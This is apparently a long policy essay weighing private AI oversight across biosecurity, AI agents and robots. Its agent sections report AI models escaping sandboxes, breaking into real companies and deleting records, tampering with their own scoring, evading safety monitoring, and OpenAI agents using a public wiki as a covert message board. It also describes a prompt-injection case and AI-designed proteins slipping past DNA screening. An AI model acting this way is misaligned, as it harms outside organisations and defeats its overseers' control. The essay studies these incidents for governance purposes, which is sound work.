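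They also admit that nobody knows how much harmful ability depends on such data. Some of that ability may come from small datasets or already public material. Restrictions can also hinder vaccine development, which uses data on dangerous viruses. Much of the data drug companies produce is already private, so restrictions would mainly affect universities and research institutes. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Steph Guerra of RAND considers open tools and data, including those from universities, the greater concern, although she says most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed".

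**Access controls** would let approved scientists use a powerful model without giving it to everyone. *Safeguarding against global catastrophe*, from the American security nonprofit NTI, proposes a framework with risk levels, tiers of access and checks on whether users are legitimate. This could work for a future model much more capable than Evo 2, but it would be a large change in academic habits. Epoch AI found that 23% of models had open weights and 58% had public code for running them, while 3.8% were available solely through an online interface that the developer controlled.

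Restrictions on models may also be hard to maintain. The Frontier Model Forum expects AI agents will increasingly be able to rebuild parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software.

DNA synthesis turns a digital design into a physical molecule. Many laboratories order DNA from commercial suppliers, which compare each order with a database of known dangerous sequences. Some suppliers also check who the customer is. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that this screening recognises known threats and their close relatives, but may miss a hazardous sequence that does not resemble any of them.

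In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to design altered versions of proteins of concern and ran the designs through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. They reported that thousands got through. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the team then worked with four DNA companies to fix the software. The updated software caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences. GlobalSpec notes that the designs were computer predictions and that nobody knows how the proteins would behave in reality.

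This is one of the better examples of private organisations fixing an AI risk. Competitors cooperated, and the repair protected against designs from any AI model, including models unknown to overseers. However, the Frontier Model Forum says that upgraded software detected only some AI-altered sequences in more recent tests, which also showed that screening will need continual updates. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that performance still varies between products.

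The same paper describes a red-team exercise in which 36 of 38 suppliers shipped genetic material from the 1918 influenza virus to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Of the 13 suppliers that belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group for screening, 12 filled the order, as did 24 of the other 25. This was a single, small exercise, but it gives little reason to think that belonging to a private body made suppliers more careful. Better software would not help much unless suppliers also find out who is buying.

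In the United States, screening has been voluntary. Teran, who works on biosecurity at NTI, describes a bipartisan bill that would require suppliers to screen orders and verify customers' identities, but warns that the sequence matching it relies on may not be enough. Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, so no supplier checks the order. A 2023 executive order encouraged the makers of these machines to screen their customers, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025).

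Of the three, controls on DNA synthesis look like the best place to start. They are the only option that works against models already in circulation, and they do not require an overseer to find every university group that trains a model. Data controls could matter more in the long run if the most dangerous abilities turn out to need data that does not yet exist. Righetti and colleagues recommend using all three, which seems right because each has significant gaps.

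### A biosecurity body or an AI body

The companies that Ball's private overseers would certify do not control data or DNA orders. An overseer could fail a biological model, but it could not make a supplier refuse an order or a database restrict a file. This is a good argument that a biosecurity organisation that learns about AI would be a better specialist overseer than an AI organisation that hires some biologists.

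Such an organisation would also know how to handle sensitive findings. Black and colleagues withheld their code and some of their methods, and Epoch AI removed safeguard details from its public database. Ball's plan relies on published standards and reputation, which are harder to maintain when the overseer cannot publish what it tested or why a model failed.

But it is not clear who would pay. A university group that gives its model away has little money for a certificate and perhaps little fear of a lawsuit. Voluntary testing has also been rare. More than 100 researchers endorsed a commitment to safety testing before release, yet Righetti and colleagues note that developers tested fewer than 2.5% of models in this way. Many of the untested models were probably harmless, so developers skipped necessary tests less often than this figure implies.

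A US overseer would also have few clients. If a third of the 13 tools of highest concern came from American developers, it would have about four, the minimum needed to break even in the earlier example. Public funding or a levy on larger AI companies seems more realistic than a market.

A body that oversaw only biological foundation models would miss much of the danger, because general AI models also contribute to it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier language models. Many scored close to 80% at choosing the right biological tool for a task, though all did worse when the question described a realistic project. They could also operate the two tools in the experiment, but not reliably. Closed models often refused when a question involved some risk.

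Beginners who could not use a specialised tool themselves might soon be able to ask an agent to use it for them. That weakens one of the protections that distinguished these models from chatbots. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that testing either technology alone could miss what the two can do together, and that "no single entity can manage these intersectional risks independently". Its members sell the general models, so they have an interest in sharing the responsibility. But the technical point is sound, and in one respect it goes against their interest. Citing recent experiments, the forum says safeguards inside individual biological tools are unlikely to be enough because agents may bypass or disable them, which means the companies selling the agents need their own safeguards.

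Some of the most useful controls on biological tools are therefore in products that Ball's biological niche would not cover. If Claude or GPT refuses to operate a dangerous tool, the refusal protects against every version of the tool, including those without safeguards. Whoever oversees Anthropic and OpenAI would have to check those refusals, using tests that probably only a biosecurity laboratory could write.

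A specialist overseer could be defined by the harm it covers rather than by the type of model, as in Hadfield and Clark's example of licensed red-teaming companies. The same staff would test Evo 2 and the biological abilities of general models, while a general overseer remained responsible for everything else the large companies do. The Belfer Center similarly describes the risk as coming from the combination of frontier models, biological data and manufacturing.

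Several such laboratories could compete to run the tests, but competition makes less sense for screening DNA orders. If suppliers could choose their screening body, the most lenient one would set the level of protection for everyone, because a person with bad intentions needs only one supplier that does not check.

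## Evidence on agents built from modified models

If Claude refuses to operate a dangerous biological tool, an agent that a startup builds on Claude may refuse too. But the startup adds its own instructions and tools, and sometimes more training, and any of these can change what the agent does. If a model's test results carried over to every agent built on it, whoever oversees Anthropic and OpenAI would already have done most of the work of overseeing agents built on their models.

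### The layers of an agent

The table divides an agent into six layers. The last column describes these layers in Manus, the computer-using agent in Ball's paper, as of early 2025.

| Layer | What it contributes | Who usually controls it | In Manus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | General abilities and habits | The model's developer | Anthropic and Alibaba |
| Further training | New skills or changed behaviour | The model's developer, or a downstream modifier | Monica AI, if it retrained a model |
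| Instructions | The task and its limits | The agent's maker and the user | Monica AI and the user |
| Tools | Ways to act, such as a web browser | The agent's maker and outside suppliers | Mainly Monica AI |
| Permissions | What the agent can reach, and which steps need approval | The agent's maker and the deployer | Monica AI and its customer |
| Deployment | The job, the setting and the supervision | The deployer, the firm that puts the agent to work | The customer |

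Some companies control nearly every part of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with Breeze, a set of agents from the business software company HubSpot. OpenAI makes both the model and the software around it, and can see how customers use the product. HubSpot relies on OpenAI's models and lets its customers configure the agents. It cannot foresee every use, and its customers cannot inspect the model.

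ChatGPT Agent and Breeze both run on OpenAI models, but they could do different kinds of damage. ChatGPT Agent visits outside websites and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Breeze works mostly inside the customer's databases, where a change in the data can trigger it without anyone approving the action. Testing the OpenAI models alone would not reveal this difference.

Security researchers found that Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, could treat text on a malicious web page as commands. This attack, called prompt injection, is far more dangerous when the system can spend money or open private accounts than when it can only answer questions.

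Staufer and colleagues warn that documents describing only the model may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. They also note that almost all the leading agents use the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so evaluators can concentrate on a few models. Both points seem right. A flaw in one of those models could affect dozens of products, so testing it thoroughly is worthwhile, but the test doesn't cover most of what is in the table above.

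The model an agent runs on can also change. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let customers choose between models from different suppliers. An overseer that audited such an agent once a year, as Ball proposes, would have to test it with every available model or limit the certificate to the models it had tested.

### What further training can change

Ball suggested a separate overseer for agents based on "heavily modified" models. Modification is a concern partly because training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour on other tasks. In 2025, Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what people want from the system.

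Hadfield describes the best-known example, in which researchers trained a publicly available model on many samples of insecure computer code. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also advised a user who was unhappy with their spouse to hire a hitman. A startup that checked only the model's coding would have missed the harmful advice.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar effect in a later, larger experiment. The company chose 80 environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) that a model could pass by cheating, and trained an Opus-class model on them. In simulated tests afterwards, the model broke out of its sandbox (a sealed test system) and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring, gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader, and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this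 training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

This is good evidence that flawed training can spread bad behaviour well beyond the original tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary customisation. Anthropic picked the 80 environments because they were faulty, whereas a startup might train a model on harmless tasks such as booking travel. In the tests, another AI model simulated the result of every action, so the modified model never acted on a real system. Anthropic also found that adding training aimed at good behaviour substantially reduced cheating.

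Harmless training can still weaken a model's safeguards, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they trained models on unrelated text. An overseer should therefore repeat the general safety tests after any substantial retraining. General AI laws have their own criteria for when someone who modifies a model takes on the original developer's duties.

It is less clear how many agents this would affect. Most of the companies in the Index that do not develop frontier models build on closed ones, which they can retrain only if the supplier allows it. They therefore probably change mainly the instructions, tools and permissions. If so, an overseer whose remit is "heavily modified" models would miss many of the agents it was meant to cover.

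### What agent developers disclose

The Index covers 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025: 12 chat products, five browser agents and 13 platforms for automating office work. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for 45 pieces of information about each and gave the companies four weeks to correct the results.

Researchers who reviewed 30 AI agents found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about outside testing for 23. They could document outside testing only for Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. For four agents, the developer had published a report on tests and risks, called a system card, that covered the agent itself and not just the model. OpenAI published two of these, and Anthropic and Google one each.

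| Type of agent | Safety information missing |
|---|---|
| Office platforms | 66% |
| Browser agents | 60% |
| Chat products | 44% |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was the only product with information in all eight safety categories. Manus and Moonshot AI's agent tied for last place, with information in one category each. HubSpot said that an outside firm had tried to break into Breeze, but gave no methods or results.

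A lack of public documentation does not prove that a company did no testing. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. A firm that sells to banks may show its test results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Even so, a buyer or regulator who relied on public information would know very little about most of these products.

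The Index also leaves out most of the companies Ball had in mind. To qualify, an agent had to attract heavy public interest or come from a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or prominent in AI safety commitments. These criteria excluded small startups and developers of agents built for a single profession. Those companies may disclose even less than the ones in the Index, but nobody has measured their disclosure in the same way.

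### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Public evidence of agents causing real damage grew quickly in 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment, and had then entered the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts how this prompted the company to search its own records. After checking 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. In August, it found a fourth case, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

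All four happened in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model tries to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environments. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
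| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that it was real |

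Permissions, instructions and monitoring all failed at once. The permissions failed because the machines could reach the internet, which Irregular or Anthropic could have prevented by checking the connections before the tests began. Anthropic was responsible for the instructions, which contained a false claim about internet access and did not identify the systems that were off limits. Neither company was watching closely enough to stop the runs, some of which lasted more than a day.

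Anthropic at first thought these were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. After a longer investigation, it said the models were also misaligned, because they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to risk harm to finish a task.

To separate the layers, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed what they saw. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the new text suggested that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when given stronger evidence that the target was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unmistakable. The internal model may have stopped by chance, since it kept attacking in most of the repeated runs.

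Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The choice of model therefore greatly affects an agent's risk. But Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed, so the permissions mattered at least as much.

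Anthropic's pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution. If a developer with full access to its model could not predict this behaviour, an overseer is unlikely to predict an agent's conduct from tests of the model alone.

The models were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that a separate filter in Claude Code would have blocked two. A startup that builds on the public version of Claude gets the model's filters from Anthropic, but presumably has to build its own equivalent of the Claude Code filter. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

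These incidents also show a risk of having many overseers, since each new body that tested powerful agents without their safeguards would be another place where a model could get out. Irregular was doing the kind of work that Ball's private overseers would do or commission. The UK's AI Security Institute had its own incident, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately included internet access.

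Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that an environment is sealed, state which systems are off limits, and monitor the model as it works. They should also check that each exercise has a solution, because agents often look for another way in when it does not. A general overseer could enforce these precautions at a few well-equipped laboratories, but a small specialised body might struggle to afford them.

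### The cases OpenAI published

OpenAI began publishing reports under a new disclosure framework in September 2026, starting with six cases (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). Another four followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of these four "critical" but took months to discover or disclose them, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

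In the best-known case, an OpenAI agent hacked the Medicare Statistics Portal, an Australian government website, in June 2026 and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The public learned of it in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

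We cannot tell from these facts which layer failed. OpenAI's training may have left the agent too willing to break in, or OpenAI may have let it reach websites it had no reason to visit. The portal must also have had a weakness, which its operator might have been able to fix. OpenAI was probably best placed to prevent the breach, because it could have restricted the agent without knowing anything about the portal.

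In another case, reported by Fortune (2026), OpenAI's agents used a nearly dormant German programming wiki as their own message board for about two months. Permissions and monitoring look like the weak layers, because the agents could write to a public website and OpenAI either did not notice for weeks or did not stop them. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether the case showed that disclosure should be compulsory.

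Investigators need records from several companies to do better than this kind of guesswork. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what an incident report should contain and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators. These would be useful rules for any overseer. Anthropic could rerun its incidents only because it had the full transcripts. If an agent startup kept the instructions and tool records but its supplier held the record of the model's reasoning, neither could rerun an incident alone.

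### Who would pay if Manus caused harm

OpenAI and Anthropic controlled the models in these cases, so it is fairly obvious whom to blame. It would be harder to assign blame if Manus emptied a stranger's bank account. Anthropic might be at fault if Claude had helped with an obvious fraud. Monica AI might be at fault if it had let the agent move money without asking anyone. The customer might be at fault for giving the agent a reckless task.

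The victim has little reason to work out which of these is true before suing. Litigation is slow and expensive, as Ball points out, so the victim would probably sue Anthropic, which could pay. Ball's safe harbour would protect Anthropic if it were certified and the customer had misused the agent. It is less clear what would happen if Monica AI had designed the agent badly, because a court would have to decide whether a careless product built on Claude counts as "misuse".

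If the safe harbour applied, the victim could seek compensation only from Monica AI and its customer. That would be fairer to Anthropic, but it could leave the victim uncompensated. Staufer and colleagues list the company behind Manus as incorporated in the Cayman Islands, and a startup may have few assets wherever it is based. To reduce this risk, legislators could protect the model's supplier only when the agent's maker is also certified or carries insurance.

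Anthropic would then have a reason to sell only to certified agent makers, which could lead more of them to join a voluntary scheme. An open-weight supplier has much less control over who uses its model, because a startup can download it without asking.

### Registering agents

A victim has to find out who is behind an agent before they can sue. Hadfield proposes a public register. Governments already require companies to register a name and an address for legal papers, so that people can sue a company without tracking down its shareholders. An agent that trades or signs contracts would similarly need a lasting public identity linked to a person or business that is responsible for it.

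Businesses would have to check an agent's registration before dealing with it. If the agent broke the law or failed to meet safety rules, the government could revoke its registration, and the agent would quickly lose its economic value. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". She also thinks that some agents may eventually need to own property and be open to being sued in their own name, which would require them to hold assets or insurance.

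The Index suggests that identifying agents is a problem. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Six agents used technical labels that made them look like an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so websites could verify their source.

Registration would help most with purchases and contracts, where the other party can check the register. It would have done little to prevent the incidents of 2026. Mythos 5 opened an account with the software library under a disposable email address, and nobody at the Medicare portal agreed to deal with an OpenAI agent. A register could still have helped to trace an agent afterwards if the agent had identified itself.

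A register also does not need a specialised overseer, because it would only record who is responsible for each agent, while others would assess whether the agent is safe. One public register could cover agents from OpenAI, Monica AI and a two-person startup, whichever private bodies certified them. Hadfield argues that the register should be public because a private scheme can bind only its own members.

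### An overseer for agents or a standard for agents

The Index provides the strongest evidence for a dedicated body. The three agents with documented outside testing all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, while the companies that build on other firms' models disclosed much less. A body that oversaw only the frontier developers would not see how Monica AI set permissions or whether HubSpot's customers switched off approvals. Someone has to examine the finished product, and an organisation that did this every day would probably become good at it.

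But an oversight body for startups would have had no authority over any of the break-ins described above. OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the models, and in Anthropic's four cases and the Hugging Face case the models were undergoing tests. A general overseer of those companies would already have had reason to inspect their training, test environments and monitoring. Ball's safe harbour also would not have covered harm from the companies' own tests.

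The objection is weaker than it looks, because the largest laboratories also publish the most. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's collection, includes 24 incidents from public sources, of which 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This distribution reflects who writes such reports as much as whose agents misbehave.

Anthropic found its own cases only by searching its records, and the two victims it had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. A startup with poor records could have had a similar incident without anyone knowing. Outside researchers have found problems in smaller companies' products. The Index lists known incidents or security concerns for eight agents, including Manus and Comet. As far as anyone can tell, these are milder than the break-ins at the large laboratories.

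Any boundary for a specialist agent overseer would be awkward. If it covered every agent, OpenAI and Anthropic would answer to a second overseer for ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. If it covered only agents built on someone else's model, two similar browser agents would fall under different bodies because only one of the companies had trained its own model.

A common standard for finished agents would avoid this. Any overseer could apply it to OpenAI as well as to Monica AI, and it could perhaps draw on the agent standards that some specialised organisations already publish. It would require testing the agent with its real tools and permissions, and testing it again when the maker retrained the model or gave the agent much wider access. Model suppliers would have to tell agent makers about known weaknesses and important updates. The startups would still need an affordable overseer willing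 to take them on, and a general body that earned most of its fees from frontier developers might not bother.

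## Safety evidence and existing law for robots

An AI agent can also control a robot, and its mistakes can then injure people directly. Governments have regulated dangerous machines for more than a century, so robots are already covered by specialised regulators, safety standards and recall procedures. The people who designed these did not have foundation models in mind, and a robot that runs on one may do things its maker never planned.

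### Robots that take orders from a language model

*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested the decisions that language models would make for a robot, using text prompts and no physical machines.

In their first experiment, the researchers copied a common robotics method in which a model estimates how well each action on a fixed list fits an instruction. One prompt described a factory robot that had to place low, medium or high trust in a person, and only the description of the person changed. GPT-3.5 was very likely to choose low trust for people described as "mute" or "gypsy". Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, tended to rate Palestinian, Muslim and Middle-Eastern people as high security risks.

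The second experiment used four chatbots available in December 2023. The researchers told each one that it controlled a robot and asked it to rate 31 harmful tasks, including theft, blackmail and sexual predation. Microsoft's Copilot rated one task acceptable, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted an instruction to take away a disabled person's mobility aid without permission.

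Azeem and colleagues call a system unsafe after a single failure, as engineers would with a critical aircraft part. This standard seems reasonable for ratings of whether a task is acceptable. They also count it as a failure when a model rates a harmful task as feasible, which is less convincing, since blackmail is feasible and a model can rate it that way without agreeing to help. The chatbots are also three years old, and they rated tasks rather than carrying them out.

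The mobility aid example still shows why language models are a new problem for machine safety. A robot that takes away someone's wheelchair makes much the same movements as one that tidies a room. Guards, force limits and emergency stops would not prevent this harm, because it comes from what the robot is told to do. Azeem and colleagues suggest that if nobody can show that a general model is safe everywhere, approving robots for particular operating conditions may be better.

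### What crash records can show

Driverless cars are the robots with the best safety data. Kusano and other researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compared its crashes with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). The journal article covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo now applies the same method to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026:

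1. It counts its own crashes from the reports that it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police records and traffic data for the same areas, leaving out freeways.
3. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since crash rates vary within a city.
4. It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32% of them to the police.

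| Type of crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |

The results have been stable. According to Waymo's summary of the 2025 article, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent than with human drivers, and the figure is now 93%. The reduction for injuries in front-to-rear collisions is smaller, at 48%.

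These are a company's figures about its own product, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the analysis. Insurance data show a similar advantage. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models. Waymo's advantage is therefore not only due to its newer cars.

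The comparison provides little evidence about driving in other conditions, because the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026) and none of the cities gets much snow. A news report, *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), points out that the federal data rarely include blocked intersections or delayed emergency vehicles. An overseer that judged companies by crashes alone would miss such problems.

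Outcome data can also distinguish safer operators from less safe ones. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was below that of human ride-hail drivers, while its competitor Cruise's was well above it, though the two companies together had driven fewer than two million miles without a human driver. But California's regulator needed the power to investigate as well as crash statistics. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian and officials accused Cruise of withholding information about the crash.

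It also needs to know how far the cars have driven. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, which Waymo publishes voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes, but without mileage data it can compare only the mix of crash types. That mix is consistent with Waymo's results, but it doesn't show whether another company's cars crash more often than human drivers do.

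### Why catastrophic misuse is harder to measure

A short calculation shows how much the frequency of harm matters. If human drivers have r crashes per mile, the chance that an equally safe company has none in m miles is

e^(−rm)

This falls below 5% once m exceeds about 3/r. A company with a perfect record would therefore need less than a million miles to show that it causes fewer injury crashes than human drivers do, and about 14 million to show the same for serious injuries. For fatal crashes it would need about 300 million miles, given the US rate of roughly one per 100 million miles. Waymo says that it has not yet driven far enough to measure its effect on deaths.

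By the same formula, an overseer would need 300 developer-years without a catastrophe to show that each developer of frontier models has less than a 1% chance per year of contributing to one. With ten developers, that would take 30 years, during which they would replace their models many times. Waymo can combine results from different software releases because they all do the same job on the same streets, but an AI model's next version may have a dangerous ability that no earlier version had.

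Ball suggests that legislators could later set targets for private overseers, such as the number of incidents in which their clients' models lead to injury or property damage. A simple count would penalise the overseer with the most clients, so legislators would need a rate, but software has no obvious unit of use comparable to the miles a vehicle drives. If they divided incidents by the number of questions a model answered, a model that helped with one biological attack would still have a very low rate if it had also answered a billion harmless questions.

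Biological models also lack a good baseline. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers, who crash often. The right baseline for a biological model is the number of attacks that would happen without it, but such attacks have been too rare to give a useful rate. Hong and colleagues included a comparison group in their trial with novices, but they measured laboratory tasks, not attacks. Attackers, unlike pedestrians, also look for the weakest safeguard and change their methods.

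Some AI misuse, such as fraud, is common enough to count. Fraudsters who use AI may have thousands of victims a year, so a target for fraud could work if investigators could trace each case to a model. Where harm is too rare to count, oversight has to rely on tests. Even Waymo, which has crash data, decides whether new software is safe enough by checking each release against set criteria beforehand. It later uses the crash data to check that process.

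### The rules that already apply

NHTSA does not approve cars before companies sell them. It collects crash reports, investigates defects and can require a recall. These powers have worked fairly well for software, since companies have recalled driverless cars by updating their software, without bringing the cars into a garage. That remedy depends on the company's control over its fleet, and the developer of an open-weight model gives up control over the copies it releases.

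Factory robots come under ISO 10218, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation, which matters because the same arm may be harmless with a soft gripper and dangerous with a blade. The revision incorporated earlier guidance on robots that work close to people and added cybersecurity requirements.

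Legged robots need additional rules because cutting the power, which makes most robot arms safe, may cause a humanoid to fall on someone. Standards experts have therefore been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. In this case, an existing organisation is providing the different rules that one type of robot needed.

In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, as a Northern Ireland Assembly document explains. Legislators have already amended the new regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* describes their concern that machinery law and the EU AI Act would overlap if both applied in full to the same machine, so they put the AI requirements into machinery law. The European Commission must write these requirements to match the AI Act's rules for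 high-risk systems, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act. The amendment also requires regulators to take the AI Act's requirements into account in aviation rules, but leaves the aviation authorities in charge.

The EU has therefore kept the substance of its general AI rules and given the work to specialists who already oversee machines. When a machine's safety functions depend on software that keeps learning, the manufacturer must have an outside "notified body" assess it. These bodies are often commercial testing firms that governments designate and manufacturers choose and pay. European robot makers already have a market close to the one Ball proposes, except that assessment is compulsory and every assessor applies the same public rules.

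### Machines without a fixed purpose

Machinery law requires the manufacturer to state a machine's intended use, consider how people might foreseeably misuse it, and protect against the hazards of both. The EU regulation also forbids a self-learning control system from taking a machine beyond its defined task and movement space. This limit is sensible for a welding robot, but the manufacturer of a humanoid that does whatever its owner asks could define the task as "household chores", which would rule out very little.

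It is also uncertain which parts of such a robot the new AI requirements will cover. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says they apply to AI that performs a safety function in a machine. A system that stops an arm before it hits someone clearly performs a safety function. A language model that turns "clear the hallway" into a series of movements has a different job, so a manufacturer might argue that the requirements don't cover it. Regulators could answer that a model whose errors injure people is a safety component, whatever the manufacturer calls it. The Commission could settle this when it writes the detailed requirements.

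Updates also make it harder to decide who is legally responsible for a robot. Under the EU regulation, anyone who changes a machine in a way its maker did not plan, and so creates a serious new hazard, takes on the maker's legal duties. This rule works well for a startup that retrains the model inside someone else's robot, but less well when a robot maker rents a model over the internet and has planned for regular updates without knowing what each will change. Waymo avoids the problem because it controls both the software and the cars.

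Azeem and colleagues cite research in which AI developers and the companies that used their models each left questions of fairness to the other. The same could happen with dangerous instructions. A model supplier may assume that the robot has its own safeguards, and the robot maker may assume that the model will refuse them.

### Extending machinery law or creating a robot overseer

Ball's decision to exclude robots from his scheme is better supported than his suggestion of a dedicated robot overseer. Robots cause harm that regulators can count, and existing bodies can investigate accidents and remove dangerous products from sale. A new private body would have to duplicate those powers or work without them. A humanoid robot in a warehouse would be regulated by the new body as well as by the authorities for machinery and workplace safety.

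However, existing law is less suitable for general-purpose robots than Ball's exclusion implies. Regulators could fill much of the gap by requiring companies to test how the finished robot responds to harmful and ambiguous instructions. They could approve it for specific settings, such as warehouses closed to the public, and require new tests before it is used in homes or fitted with a substantially different model. Whoever oversees the model's supplier would still need to check how the model responds to dangerous requests, since one model may control robots from many companies.

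The best argument for a new body is that it might hire people with the right expertise sooner. Machinery assessors who have spent their careers on brakes and guards may not know how to test a language model. But they could buy those tests from an AI laboratory, which would have little need for a separate robot regulator.

Outcome targets could come next for some robots. Warehouses already record injuries to human workers, which would provide a baseline, and robot makers could report accidents together with hours of operation. Targets would be harder to set for home robots because nobody records most domestic injuries or the hours people spend on chores. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission does not generally approve household products before sale, and it has no reporting order for home robots equivalent to NHTSA's for vehicle crashes. If humanoids become common in American homes before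 that changes, a dedicated overseer would add more there than in factories or on the roads.

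## Field studies of auditors and regulators in other industries

European robot makers choose and pay the firms that assess their machines, as AI developers would under Ball's plan. Studies of how honestly assessors work under this arrangement in several other industries have produced mostly discouraging results. Researchers have rarely compared specialised overseers with general ones, so the evidence on specialisation comes mainly from case histories.

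### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there must submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant normally hires its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants:

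1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the cost of a proper audit. The other plants paid 24,000 rupees on average, which did not.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

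Auditors hired by the plants they inspected often seem to have invented their results. They reported that 93% of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but 59% exceeded it in repeat readings. Many of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| Share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Repeat readings |
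|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Plants with an assigned auditor | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings. The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. The plants also polluted less, and the dirtiest ones reduced their pollution the most.

Lack of expertise does not explain the false reports. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them. More specialised auditors would probably have behaved much the same while the plants chose and paid them.

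Gujarat already had a penalty similar to Ball's collective revocation. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification, and its reports for other plants could become void. The threat did not keep auditors honest, probably because hardly anyone checked their readings. Besides having the power to revoke licences, Ball's licensing authority would therefore need to repeat some of the overseers' tests itself.

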